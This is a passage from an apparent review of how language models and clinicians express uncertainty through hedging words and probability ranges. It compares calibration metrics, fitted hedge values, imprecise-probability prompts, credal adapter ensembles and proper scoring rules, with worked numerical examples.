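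They fit a curve by choosing α and β so that its mean and variance match the survey answers. With a flat prior, the doctor's trapezoid for "likely" gives a distribution with mean 0.725 and variance 0.0094, so the matching curve is about Beta(14.7, 5.6).

The data for medical phrases came from a survey of 142 radiologists. About 5% of them took "possibly" to mean a probability of 0 to 5%, while 17% took it to mean 25 to 75%. As in other group surveys, the fitted curve mixes disagreement between people with the vagueness of the word. A beta distribution also cannot have two separate peaks between 0 and 1, so it would hide a split between two groups of readers.

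Their generalized ECE works like this:

1. Divide the scale into bins, and split each answer among the bins according to how much of its phrase's distribution lies in each one.
2. In each bin, calculate the share of correct answers, counting each answer by its weight in that bin.
3. Find the gap between that share and the average probability in the bin.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each one by the total weight of the answers in its bin.

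If every phrase stands for one exact probability, each answer falls into a single bin and the result is the ordinary ECE.

Suppose that a model marks 100 answers "likely", uses no other hedge, and gets 58 right. Every answer splits in the same way, so the share correct is 58% in every bin. The table uses the distribution from the doctor's trapezoid and adds a column for a model that gets 72.5% right, which is exactly the word's mean:

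| Bin | Share of each "likely" | Average probability in bin | Gap if 58% are correct | Gap if 72.5% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

For the model with 58 correct answers, the weighted average of the gaps is 0.148, or 0.149 with very narrow bins. Reading the hedge as a point estimate of 0.725 gives nearly the same gap, 0.145. Wang and colleagues use 100 bins and find that the number of bins makes little difference to their reliability diagrams, whereas ordinary reliability diagrams can change dramatically.

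### When vagueness counts as error

The measures differ more when the model uses the word well. If 72.5% of the answers are correct, the error is zero under the point reading, but the generalized ECE is 0.079 with ten bins and 0.081 with very narrow ones. No other success rate would give a lower generalized ECE, so a model that used only this word could not score below about 0.08.

Vaguer words have a higher minimum generalized ECE. If "maybe" is Beta(2, 2), a speaker who says it about claims that are true exactly half the time scores 0.19. A speaker with the same record who says "exactly equal probability" scores close to 0. Wang and colleagues use this pair of phrases to argue for distributions, since both mean roughly 50% but one is much less definite. Their measure distinguishes between the phrases, but it does so by counting the vagueness of "maybe" as miscalibration.

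This happens because the measure treats each phrase as if the speaker had randomly drawn an exact probability from the phrase's distribution. For the speaker to be calibrated, answers with a draw of 0.9 would have to be correct more often than answers with a draw of 0.6. But the draw doesn't depend on the answer, so it acts like the random error in people's ratings, except that the tester adds it.

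With more than one phrase, the measure can even prefer the wrong speaker. Suppose the distribution for "probable" rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.67, and the one for "improbable" falls in a straight line, with a mean of 0.33. Two speakers use each phrase 300 times:

- For one speaker, 200 of the "probable" claims and 100 of the "improbable" ones are true, exactly as the means imply. At a probability of 0.9, "probable" claims have nine times the weight of "improbable" ones, so the weighted share of true claims is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.63. This looks like severe overconfidence, and the generalized ECE is 0.17.
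- For the other speaker, all of the "probable" claims are true and all of the "improbable" ones are false. The weighted share at 0.9 is then exactly 0.9. The two figures also match at every other probability, so the generalized ECE is 0.

The speaker who hedged claims that never failed gets a perfect result on this measure. The effect is smaller with real distributions for such words, because they are narrower. Still, the spread of the phrases tends to flatten the calibration curve, because each point averages the records of several phrases.

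### Scoring by degree of fit

A membership function suggests another score, namely how well the word fits the observed success rate. For 58 correct answers out of 100, the degree of fit is (0.58 − 0.50)/0.15, or 0.53, so this rate is a borderline case of "likely". This score is only an illustration, not an established measure, but it shows what the other two leave out:

| Share of "likely" answers that are correct | Gap from the point 0.725 | Generalized ECE | Degree of fit |
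|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.145 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| 65% | 0.075 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 72.5% | 0 | 0.081 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.075 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |

At 65% and 80%, the doctor would call "likely" a perfectly good word, and only the degree of fit matches her judgment. At 95%, the word does poorly on all three scores. Its degree of fit would be high if the score used a rising curve, so a tester has to say whose curve the score uses.

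Degree of fit also has a weakness, because a model that called every answer "possible" could score well. Many people think that word fits a wide range of rates. The tester would need a second measure, such as AUROC, to check whether the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones.

The score is also sensitive to chance. With 58 correct answers out of 100, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 68%. The degree of fit goes from 0 to 1 over that range, so 100 answers are too few to tell whether this model misuses "likely".

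### Radiologists and their phrases

Wang and colleagues applied the generalized ECE to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Each pair described scans of the same patient taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the truth, since a CT scan shows more detail. The language model Llama 3 8B extracted each condition and its hedge. On a hand-labeled sample of about 150 reports, it was right 97% of the time for X-ray reports and 91% for CT reports.

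CT reports contain hedges too, so the answers used for scoring are also uncertain. The method counts a hedged CT finding as true in proportion to how much of the hedge's distribution lies above 0.5. The distribution for the doctor's "likely" lies entirely above 0.5, so a finding that a CT report calls "likely" would count as confirmed. But the distribution's mean implies that 27 or 28 of every 100 such findings would be wrong. Patients who need a CT scan within hours of an X-ray are also probably not typical of X-ray patients.

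The radiologists were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and tended to be overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. Individual radiologists differed in their calibration and in the words they favored, with one often writing "may" and another "likely".

The radiologists as a group were underconfident when they expressed low certainty, as with "possibly", and overconfident when they expressed high certainty, as with "likely". Ariely and colleagues would call both overconfidence, since the judgments are too extreme at both ends. Wang and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier research on how people perceive probabilities. But the generalized ECE also finds this pattern for the speaker whose "probable" and "improbable" claims are true exactly as often as the means imply, so the method may have produced part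 of the radiologists' pattern. Scoring the same reports with each phrase reduced to its mean would show how much. The differences between conditions are harder to explain this way, because each phrase has the same distribution for every condition.

### Swapping one phrase for another

The usual ways to correct calibration adjust numbers. Advice to lower 0.8 to 0.7 is little use to a radiologist who dictates words, so Wang and colleagues calculate which phrases to swap. They treat this as a problem of optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Here the material is the uses of each phrase:

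1. For every pair of phrases, they calculate how the generalized ECE would change if the second replaced the first everywhere, then divide by how common the first phrase is. Suppose "likely" makes up half of all hedges, and replacing it with "maybe" would lower the ECE from 0.15 to 0.10. The cost of that swap is (0.10 − 0.15)/0.5 = −0.10, and a negative cost is an improvement.
2. They search for the set of swaps with the lowest total cost. A penalty discourages plans that greatly change how often each phrase appears.
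3. The result is a table of proportions. An entry of 0.3 from "likely" to "maybe" means that 30% of the uses of "likely" should become "maybe".

The plan recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may" for edema, a build-up of fluid. Such swaps improved calibration on reports held back for testing.

The costs are approximate, because each is calculated as if the other phrases stayed the same, while the plan may change several at once. With a partial swap, the radiologist also doesn't know which 30% of cases to change. If the choice is random, patients with the same evidence get different words, and the words carry less information. To limit this, Wang and colleagues chose settings that make partial swaps rare. They also warn against plans that would turn every "present" into "maybe", which could improve calibration while making the reports much less useful. They had not tested whether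 radiologists would accept such advice or could follow it.

### Language models with twelve phrases

The same paper tested language models on 1,000 science exam questions from a dataset called SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models gave their confidence either as a number or as one of 12 phrases, from "impossible" to "definitely". All three of the larger models date from 2024, so the results say little about how well current models are calibrated. The ECE figures were:

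| Model | SciQ, numbers | SciQ, phrases | TruthfulQA, numbers | TruthfulQA, phrases | TruthfulQA, phrases after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Phrases did better than numbers in every case. But these figures don't show whether a distribution describes a phrase better than a point does, because Wang and colleagues reduced each phrase's distribution to its mean here to allow a fair comparison with older methods.

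The result also depends on who decides what the phrases mean. GPT-4o proposed both the 12 phrases and their distributions. In a separate comparison that apparently used the generalized ECE, GPT-4o scored 0.11 on SciQ with its own set of phrases and 0.20 with phrases and meanings from a survey of people. The survey phrases may have had wider distributions, which alone would raise the score. Still, the good results for phrases assume that readers understand them as GPT-4o does, and people apparently don't.

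Swapping phrases helped a lot on TruthfulQA, where calibration was poor. On SciQ it made little difference for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already well calibrated, but it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's ECE from 0.17 to 0.06. An older method that replaces each phrase with its success rate on other questions did about as well, but it produces numbers instead of words.

The models answered roughly 70% of the SciQ questions correctly but only about a third of those in TruthfulQA. Ariely and colleagues note that people, too, are generally overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A phrase may therefore score poorly on TruthfulQA as much because the questions are hard as because of the choice of phrase.

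### Fitting the numbers to the answers

VOCAL, the method from Duan and colleagues, calculates the values for a model's hedges that would best predict which answers are correct, rather than testing whether the answers match the meaning people give those hedges.

They first tried their lookup table of human ratings for 115 expressions. When an answer contained several hedges, they averaged the values, as people seem to do. The table predicted correctness better than chance for seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school math problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 and more confidently worded answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

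VOCAL replaces the human values with values fitted on 300 questions from each dataset. Each answer gets a confidence c, the average of the values of its hedges. The penalty is −log c if the answer is correct and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong, and VOCAL adjusts the values to minimize the average penalty. If "likely" were the only hedge in 100 answers, 58 of them correct, the total penalty would be −58 log c − 42 log(1 − c), which is smallest when c equals the success rate, 0.58.

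Many hedges are too rare to fit reliably, so VOCAL also pulls the values of similar expressions toward each other. By default, it measures similarity by shared three-character sequences, which are a poor guide to meaning. "Likely" shares all four of its sequences with "unlikely" and none with "probable", so the rule treats it as similar to its opposite but not to its near-synonym. The pull is weak, but it most affects the rare hedges it is meant to help.

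On new questions, the fitted values raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the math problems from 0.41 to about 0.6. On SciQ, GPT-4o reached 0.70, compared with 0.66 and 0.65 for two methods based on its word probabilities. VOCAL beat both of those methods in five of six comparisons and often came close to methods that need several answers to each question. Its average ECE for GPT-4o on three datasets was 0.13, about the same as the better alternatives, and a standard correction lowered this to 0.03. A model's choice of hedges evidently contains useful information about whether its answer is right, even when the human table doesn't capture it.

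### Is a fitted value still a meaning?

Duan and colleagues describe the fitted values as showing how much confidence each expression conveys for a model, and conclude that models and humans differ greatly. Some of the values are hard to accept as meanings:

| Model and dataset | Expression | Fitted value | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SciQ | "almost certain" | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | "very likely" | 0.355 | 0.853 |
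| GPT-4o, SciQ | "likely" | 0.000 | 0.655 |
| GPT-3.5, medical exam | "likely" | 0.997 | 0.655 |
| GPT-3.5, medical exam | "highly likely" | 0.008 | – |
| GPT-3.5, medical exam | "not definite" | 0.999 | – |

Sparse data are a more plausible explanation for these values than differences in meaning, which would require "likely" to mean "impossible" to GPT-4o and "not definite" to mean "definite" to GPT-3.5. With 300 training questions, a few wrong answers could push a rare hedge's value to 0. Eight expressions for GPT-4o, including "very likely" and "because", have the same value of 0.355, which also suggests that the data did little to distinguish them.

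Some of the expressions may not be hedges. On the medical exam, "most likely" has a fitted value of 1.000 for GPT-3.5. But such exams often ask for "the most likely underlying cause", so a model can repeat the phrase without expressing confidence in its answer. The fitted list for that exam also includes "choice", "given" and "important".

More data would remove the odd values, but a success rate would still depend on the speaker's knowledge as well as on the word. Suppose the doctor writes "likely" only when she estimates the probability of pneumonia at about 0.72, but she tends to overestimate it, and only 58% of those patients have pneumonia. She has used the word correctly, but her estimate is wrong. A fitted value of 0.58 would treat her mistake as part of the word's meaning. If she then moved to a clinic with easier cases and was right 80% of the time, "likely" would appear to have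 changed its meaning, although she used it as before.

The fitted value is still useful for prediction. A colleague who knows the doctor's record should expect pneumonia in about 58% of the patients she calls likely to have it, whatever "likely" ordinarily means. People make the same adjustment for a friend whose "five minutes" always turns out to be twenty. But the phrase doesn't come to mean twenty minutes, so the friend is still late.

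Fitted values remove the error that a calibration test is supposed to find, as in the example of the twenty patients. On new questions of the same kind, an ECE based on fitted values shows only whether the model's answers with each hedge are right about as often as before. This is enough for a program that uses hedges to decide which answers to send to a human for checking, but someone who reads "likely pneumonia" without the fitted table will still take it to mean a probability above 58%.

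## Models that report or compute probability ranges

The value that Duan and colleagues fit to "likely" is still one number, so it cannot show whether a model's estimate of 0.58 is precise or rough. Two studies obtain probability ranges directly from models, without using hedges. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models to state lower and upper probabilities. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) computed them from several fine-tuned versions of the same model.

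### Four prompts

Yang and colleagues argue that a single confidence figure mixes first-order uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, with second-order uncertainty, which covers all other doubt. One of their examples asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India as options. England and Wales hosted it together. A model that gives England and Wales 0.5 each may have information that both are right, or it may be guessing between them. A range could separate the two cases, because a well-informed model would give a narrow range around 0.5 and a guessing model would give a wide one.

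They wrote four prompts:

1. The model sets a price for a bet on each answer. The bet pays $1 if the answer is correct, and the prices must add up to exactly $1. This still gives one number per answer.
2. The model gives each answer a lower probability, the smallest it considers plausible, and an upper probability, the largest it considers defensible.
3. Several models, or several runs of one model, each give every answer one probability. The resulting credal set supplies the range for each answer.
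4. The model rates how possible each answer is, from 0 to 1, and how possible it is that the right answer is missing from the list. These ratings need not add up to 1, so a high rating for a missing answer takes nothing away from the others.

A program checks the replies to the first two prompts and prompts the model again if they are inconsistent. If exactly one answer is correct, someone whose betting prices added up to $1.20 would pay $1.20 for a set of bets that returns only $1. For ranges, the lower probabilities must add up to no more than 1 and the upper ones to at least 1, because otherwise no probability distribution would fit within the ranges. Yang and colleagues enforce only the rule about lower probabilities, because their score for a whole question doesn't use the upper ones.

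Models often break such rules when nothing enforces them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up the confidence that models gave to the four options of multiple-choice questions. The average total ranged from about 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the user proposed the answers, and from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. The checks remove this inconsistency, but a model could still pass them by giving every answer an uninformative range of 0 to 1.

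### From ranges to a score

For a single answer, the score is the width of its range. If England gets 0.4 to 0.6, the width is 0.2.

For a whole question, the exact measure is maximum mean imprecision, the largest gap between the upper and lower probabilities of any possible group of answers, such as "England or India". The number of groups doubles with each extra answer, so Yang and colleagues use a shortcut that is never smaller than the exact value. They subtract the sum of the lower probabilities from 1. If the lower probabilities are 0.4 for England, 0.3 for Wales and 0 for the other two options, the score is 0.3. A model that gives all four options exactly 0.25 scores 0, and one that gives all four a range of 0 to 1 scores 1.

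For possibility ratings, the score is the second-highest rating divided by the highest. This can mislead on the cricket question, where a model with full information should rate England and Wales equally possible. It would then score 1, the same as a model that has no information about which of the two is right.

### A puzzle with two kinds of uncertainty

Yang and colleagues built a letter puzzle to vary the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The model sees examples of words and their coded versions, and has to apply the same code to a new word. The code moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so FISH becomes USVF. Each coded letter then turns lower case with probability p, so the examples might show "uSVF" or "UsVf". The scoring ignores case. Raising p adds ambiguity that more examples can't remove, while adding examples makes the code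 easier to work out.

With 80 examples, they raised p from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty in GPT-5 mini's plain confidence statements and betting prices rose roughly in line with p. The widths of its ranges hardly changed, although the possibility score rose somewhat. Then they fixed p at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and gave narrower ranges, but its plain confidence did not reflect the improvement.

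That low confidence may have been reasonable. Even a model that has worked out the code should give the exact string "USVF" a probability of only 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, because each letter has a 0.75 chance of being upper case. The scoring would still count "USVF" as correct. So the model may have reported its confidence in the exact string, while the tester measured whether the letters were right. The width of the range did separate the doubt about the code from the doubt about case, as Yang and colleagues intended, but asking for a single probability that the letters are right, whatever their case, might have done the same.

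### Ranges on ordinary questions

In the main comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that each had one correct answer. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, while MAQA and AmbigQA contain open questions, from which Yang and colleagues removed the ambiguous ones here. They drew 200 questions from each set and ran everything five times. The table gives the AUROC of each score for separating right answers from wrong ones:

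| Model and questions | Plain confidence | Top four answers | Lower and upper probabilities | Five runs | Possibility ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.681 |
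| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.678 |

For GPT-5, asking for lower and upper probabilities made almost no difference. The gain on MMLU-Pro was 0.003, much less than the variation between repeats, and on AmbigQA plain confidence did slightly better. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were large enough to matter, between 0.04 and 0.05 on all three sets.

Part of Gemini's gain may come from considering rival answers. In the "top four" method, the model lists its four best answers with a probability for each, and the tester uses only the probability of the top one. This method uses no probability ranges, yet it accounts for more than half of Gemini's gain on MMLU-Pro. It accounts for almost none of the gain on AmbigQA, so considering rival answers can't fully explain Gemini's improvement.

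The width could also just reflect ordinary confidence. Because a range cannot go above 1, one that starts at 0.95 can be at most 0.05 wide, while one that starts at 0.5 can be up to 0.5 wide. Narrow ranges would then tend to go with high probabilities, and the width would separate right answers from wrong ones even if it held no extra information. The letter puzzle is some evidence against this, since plain confidence fell there while the width stayed the same. Comparing the width with the midpoint of the same ranges would test this directly, but the published comparison does not include that test.

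The entropy of the betting prices identified ambiguous questions better than every alternative that Yang and colleagues tried, including asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous. This entropy measures how evenly the prices are spread over the answers, without using ranges. On a version of MAQA with reference frequencies from a large collection of texts, the prices also ranked pairs of questions by ambiguity correctly 73% of the time, against 66% for the entropy of the model's predictive distribution. A set of point probabilities can therefore show that several answers are plausible, but not how firm each probability is.

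Yang and colleagues also compared rules for predicting which answer the model would choose on AmbigQA. The best rule was to pick the answer with the highest lower probability, which matched the model's choices more often than picking the highest upper probability or the highest single probability. If hedges work the same way, "likely" might depend mainly on the bottom of the range.

### How wide should a range be?

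AUROC depends only on order, so a model could halve the width of all its ranges without changing its score. To check whether the ranges are wide enough, a tester has to compare them with the facts.

Related tests suggest that models state ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked models for ranges that should contain a numerical quantity 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models gave 95% ranges for population statistics such as rates of disease, and the ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Both studies fixed the problem with conformal prediction, which widens ranges until they contain the true value as often as intended on questions with known answers. However, both studies tested ranges for quantities, and a tester can check probability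 ranges only by measuring how many of a large set of claims are true.

The width of a range also depends on how the tester asks for it. Yang and colleagues' prompt defines the two ends with the words "plausible" and "defensible", which are themselves vague. In the letter puzzle, the score for the same task was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with possibility ratings and 0.5 to 0.65 with repeated runs. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that stated confidence changes with the prompt and the response scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models cluster their answers on a few round numbers and that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than one from 0 to 100. Part of the width of a range such as 0.7 to 0.9 may therefore come from models' preference for round numbers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes roughly rational self-reports, which nobody can fully verify.

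### Ranges from several versions of a model

Manchingal and colleagues train five LoRA adapters for a model instead of relying on self-reports. These adapters are small sets of extra weights that change the model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. All five learn from the same dataset, but each uses a different random resample of the examples, a different learning rate and a different choice of which parts of the model to adjust. The data provide no basis for preferring one of these settings over another, so the researchers treat all five results as reasonable versions of the model.

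Manchingal and colleagues keep the smallest and largest probability that any of the five adapters gives each answer. These are the exact bounds on each answer's probability in the credal set that contains the five distributions and every weighted average of them. The usual method, averaging the adapters' probabilities, cannot distinguish five adapters that are each certain of a different answer from five that all give every answer a probability of 0.2.

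The model commits to an answer only if its lower bound is above the upper bound of every rival, a rule known as interval dominance. Suppose three adapters assess a patient with a cough:

| Adapter | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Range | 0.55–0.70 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.10–0.20 |

The lower bound for pneumonia, 0.55, is above the upper bounds of both other diagnoses, so the model commits to pneumonia. If a fourth adapter gives 0.45 for pneumonia, 0.50 for bronchitis and 0.05 for heart failure, the lower bound for pneumonia drops to 0.45 and the upper bound for bronchitis rises to 0.50, so the model no longer commits. It returns every answer whose upper bound is at least 0.45, the highest lower bound, which includes pneumonia and bronchitis but not heart failure. The average for pneumonia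 would still be 0.575, compared with about 0.31 for bronchitis.

Interval dominance is the most cautious of the standard rules for choosing with a credal set. It can leave the choice open even when every adapter prefers the same answer. If one adapter gives pneumonia 0.45 and bronchitis 0.40, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.47, both favor pneumonia. But interval dominance doesn't select pneumonia, because its lower bound of 0.45 is below the upper bound of 0.47 for bronchitis. The separate ranges don't show that pneumonia was ahead each time, whereas a rule that used the whole credal set would keep that information.

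### How often the models commit

Manchingal and colleagues tested the rule on 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice science sets, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. The adapters had trained only on OpenBookQA. The last column shows how accurate the averaged adapters are when they answer the same number of questions, starting with those on which the average is most decisive:

| Model and questions | Commits | Accuracy when it commits | Accuracy of the averaged adapters |
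|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenBookQA | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OpenBookQA | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-Challenge | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

Keeping the ranges didn't improve accuracy in two of the six rows, and improved it by less than two points in the other four. Manchingal and colleagues attribute the good ranking of answers mostly to the group of adapters. The ranges also determine when to answer, whereas a tester who uses the average has to choose a cutoff.

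On open questions, the rule was close to a cutoff. It made the same decision as "answer if every adapter gives this answer at least 0.5" on 2,241 of 2,250 questions. Much of this agreement arises because, if every adapter gives an answer more than half of its probability, no rival can reach half with any of them, so the rule must commit. The upper bounds could matter only when the best answer's lower bound was below 0.5, and they rarely changed the outcome.

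The rule is useful when the evidence is bad. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, the three models committed to an answer on 31% to 48% of questions when given the right passage. When Manchingal and colleagues substituted a wrong passage, without changing the rule, the models committed on 4% to 8%. When a model still committed, it was right at most a third of the time. All five adapters share one original model, so they can also share its mistakes, and their range will be narrow when they do.

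### The 24 of 30 bins

A tester can also check whether the success rate lies inside the range. Manchingal and colleagues sorted the multiple-choice questions into bins by the midpoint of the chosen answer's range, then checked whether the share of correct answers in each bin fell between the bin's average lower and upper bounds. It did in 24 of 30 bins (13 of 14 for OpenBookQA and 11 of 16 for ARC-Challenge). In the other six, the share of correct answers was below the average lower bound.

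This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bins differ greatly in size and width. For each model and dataset, the most confident bin contains 58% to 88% of the questions, and its average range is only 0.02 to 0.04 wide. In four of these six bins, the accuracy fell outside the range. For Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge, the range was 0.96 to 1.00 and the accuracy was 0.94. The reported averages imply that ranges in the other bins were about half the scale wide, so the accuracy could easily fall inside them. Slightly more than half of the 3,000 answers were in bins whose accuracy fell outside the range. The misses in the most confident bins were only one or two percentage points, so the ranges were a little too narrow where the adapters agreed most.

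More adapters would widen the ranges, since an extra adapter can lower the minimum or raise the maximum but can't narrow the range. With Llama on a separate set of CoQA questions, going from two adapters to five cut the share of cases in which the model committed to a first word from 38.6% to 26.6%. A range of 0.6 to 0.8 from two adapters therefore doesn't mean the same thing as that range from five, and no particular number of adapters is the natural choice.

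The width also depends on what counts as one answer. In one CoQA example, the question is what families make for Diwali, according to a passage about the festival. The five adapters' probabilities for "special" as the first word ranged from 0.03 to 0.94, mainly because some gave more probability to "Special" with a capital letter. Grouping answers with the same meaning, such as "special food" and "special holiday meals", narrowed the range to 0.78 to 1.00, so most of the original width did not reflect doubt about the answer. Credal sets for other purposes raise similar problems. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) measured the variety of model-written stories and attributed 39% to 72% of what they call epistemic uncertainty to the method of choosing each next word.

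### Does "likely" express a range?

Neither study connects ranges to hedges. Yang and colleagues asked models for numbers, and Manchingal and colleagues read probabilities from the models without asking about confidence. A model could give a range of 0.6 to 0.8 when asked for one and still use "likely" for an unrelated reason.

The closest evidence comes from Liu and Cohan, who measured the average confidence behind each hedge. Keeping all the confidence values instead of the average would give a spread for "likely". But that spread would show only that the word covers several probabilities, not that the model lacks an exact probability for any one answer.

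Their results also suggest that models distinguish poorly between hedges. Expressions were ranked by confidence in each task, and the average correlation between these rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, when sentences with no hedge were excluded. If the choice between "likely" and "possibly" is only weakly related to the level of confidence, it may reveal little about the width of a range.

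A direct test could use the bag of colored balls again. In one bag, 72 of 100 balls are red and 28 are blue. In another, 50 are red, 6 are blue and nobody has seen the other 44, each of which is either red or blue. The probability of drawing red is exactly 0.72 for the first bag and anywhere from 0.50 to 0.94 for the second, so the midpoints are equal. The experimenter would:

1. Ask the model to describe in words, without numbers, how likely a red ball is. This would cover the bag with unseen balls and bags with every known number of red balls from 0 to 100.
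2. Repeat each question many times with different objects and phrasings, and record how often the model uses each expression, including additions such as "but it's hard to say".
3. Look for a bag with a known number of red balls that produces the same mix of expressions as the bag with unseen balls.
4. In separate conversations, ask for the lower and upper probability of red, to check that the model understood the bags.

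If the bag with 72 red balls produces the same mix of expressions, the model's wording follows the midpoint. If the bag with 50 does, the wording follows the lower bound, as the models' choice of answer did on AmbigQA. In either case the hedge conveys only a single probability, even if the model can state the correct range when asked. If no bag matches, the wording conveys something that a single probability does not. The experimenter would then have to rule out that the model guesses a different number of red balls each time, which would produce a mixture of the expressions for several known bags.

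The same comparison could then be made with ordinary questions. The model would first answer in its own words, and the experimenter would ask for the range in a separate conversation so that the hedge could not influence the numbers. The experimenter would then compare the hedges in pairs of answers whose ranges had the same midpoint but different widths, such as 0.70 to 0.74 and 0.50 to 0.94. Because the width depends on the prompt, any difference in the hedges would have to appear with several prompts and, for open models, with ranges from adapters as well. If the hedges did not differ, a range could still describe what readers take "likely" to mean, but not what the model was unsure about.

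## Mathematical results on scoring ranges and sets of probabilities

A model that can state ranges will learn to state honest ones only if its score rewards honesty. Scores that reward honest single probabilities have existed since 1950, but several groups have proved that no score of the same simple kind exists for ranges. The replies to these proofs all require something extra, such as the speaker's attitude to error or how the reader makes decisions.

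### Why honesty pays for a single number

Suppose the doctor believes that the probability of pneumonia is p and reports r. The Brier score charges her (1 − r)² if the patient has pneumonia and r² if not, so her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report affects only the term (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Her expected penalty is therefore lowest only when she reports her true belief, p, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Other reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between her report and the outcome, and her belief were 0.7, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

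Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, trace this use of scores to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who worried that people might set prices for bets strategically. A bookmaker who thinks a $1 bet is worth $0.50, but expects the customer to value it at $0.75, may announce a price of $0.70, whereas a forecaster who faces a penalty instead has no customer to exploit.

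The Brier score also discourages inconsistency. Someone who gives pneumonia 0.6 and "no pneumonia" 0.7 gets a total penalty of 0.65 if the patient has it and 0.45 if not. Changing the two numbers to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the penalty to 0.605 and 0.405 respectively, so the score improves either way. The models that gave four answer options a total confidence well above 100% could improve their scores in the same way.

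Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper scores are useful for estimating probability distributions as well as evaluating forecasts. The same score can therefore be used both to test a model's honesty and to train the model.

### Counting the true claims

The simplest way to test ranges is to count how many claims are true. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) calls a set of ranges calibrated if that number lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims the range 0.575 to 0.875, which came from the doctor's curve for "likely". The sums are 57.5 and 87.5, so the model passes if 58 to 87 of the claims are true.

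The test fits a practical purpose. A hospital that needs one course of antibiotics per pneumonia patient could plan for between 58 and 87 courses, and a cautious manager would order 87. Höltgen argues that ranges let people account for their aversion to risk in this way.

The result depends on which claims the tester groups together. Suppose a model calls 50 claims "likely", with a range of 0.575 to 0.875, and another 50 "unlikely", with a range of 0.125 to 0.425. Across all 100 claims, the lower bounds sum to 35 and the upper bounds to 65. If every "likely" claim is false and every "unlikely" one is true, the model still passes, because 50 claims are true. A tester should therefore count the true claims separately for each hedge. Even then, a model whose long-run success rate on "likely" claims is exactly 0.575 would fail by chance about half the time on 100 such claims.

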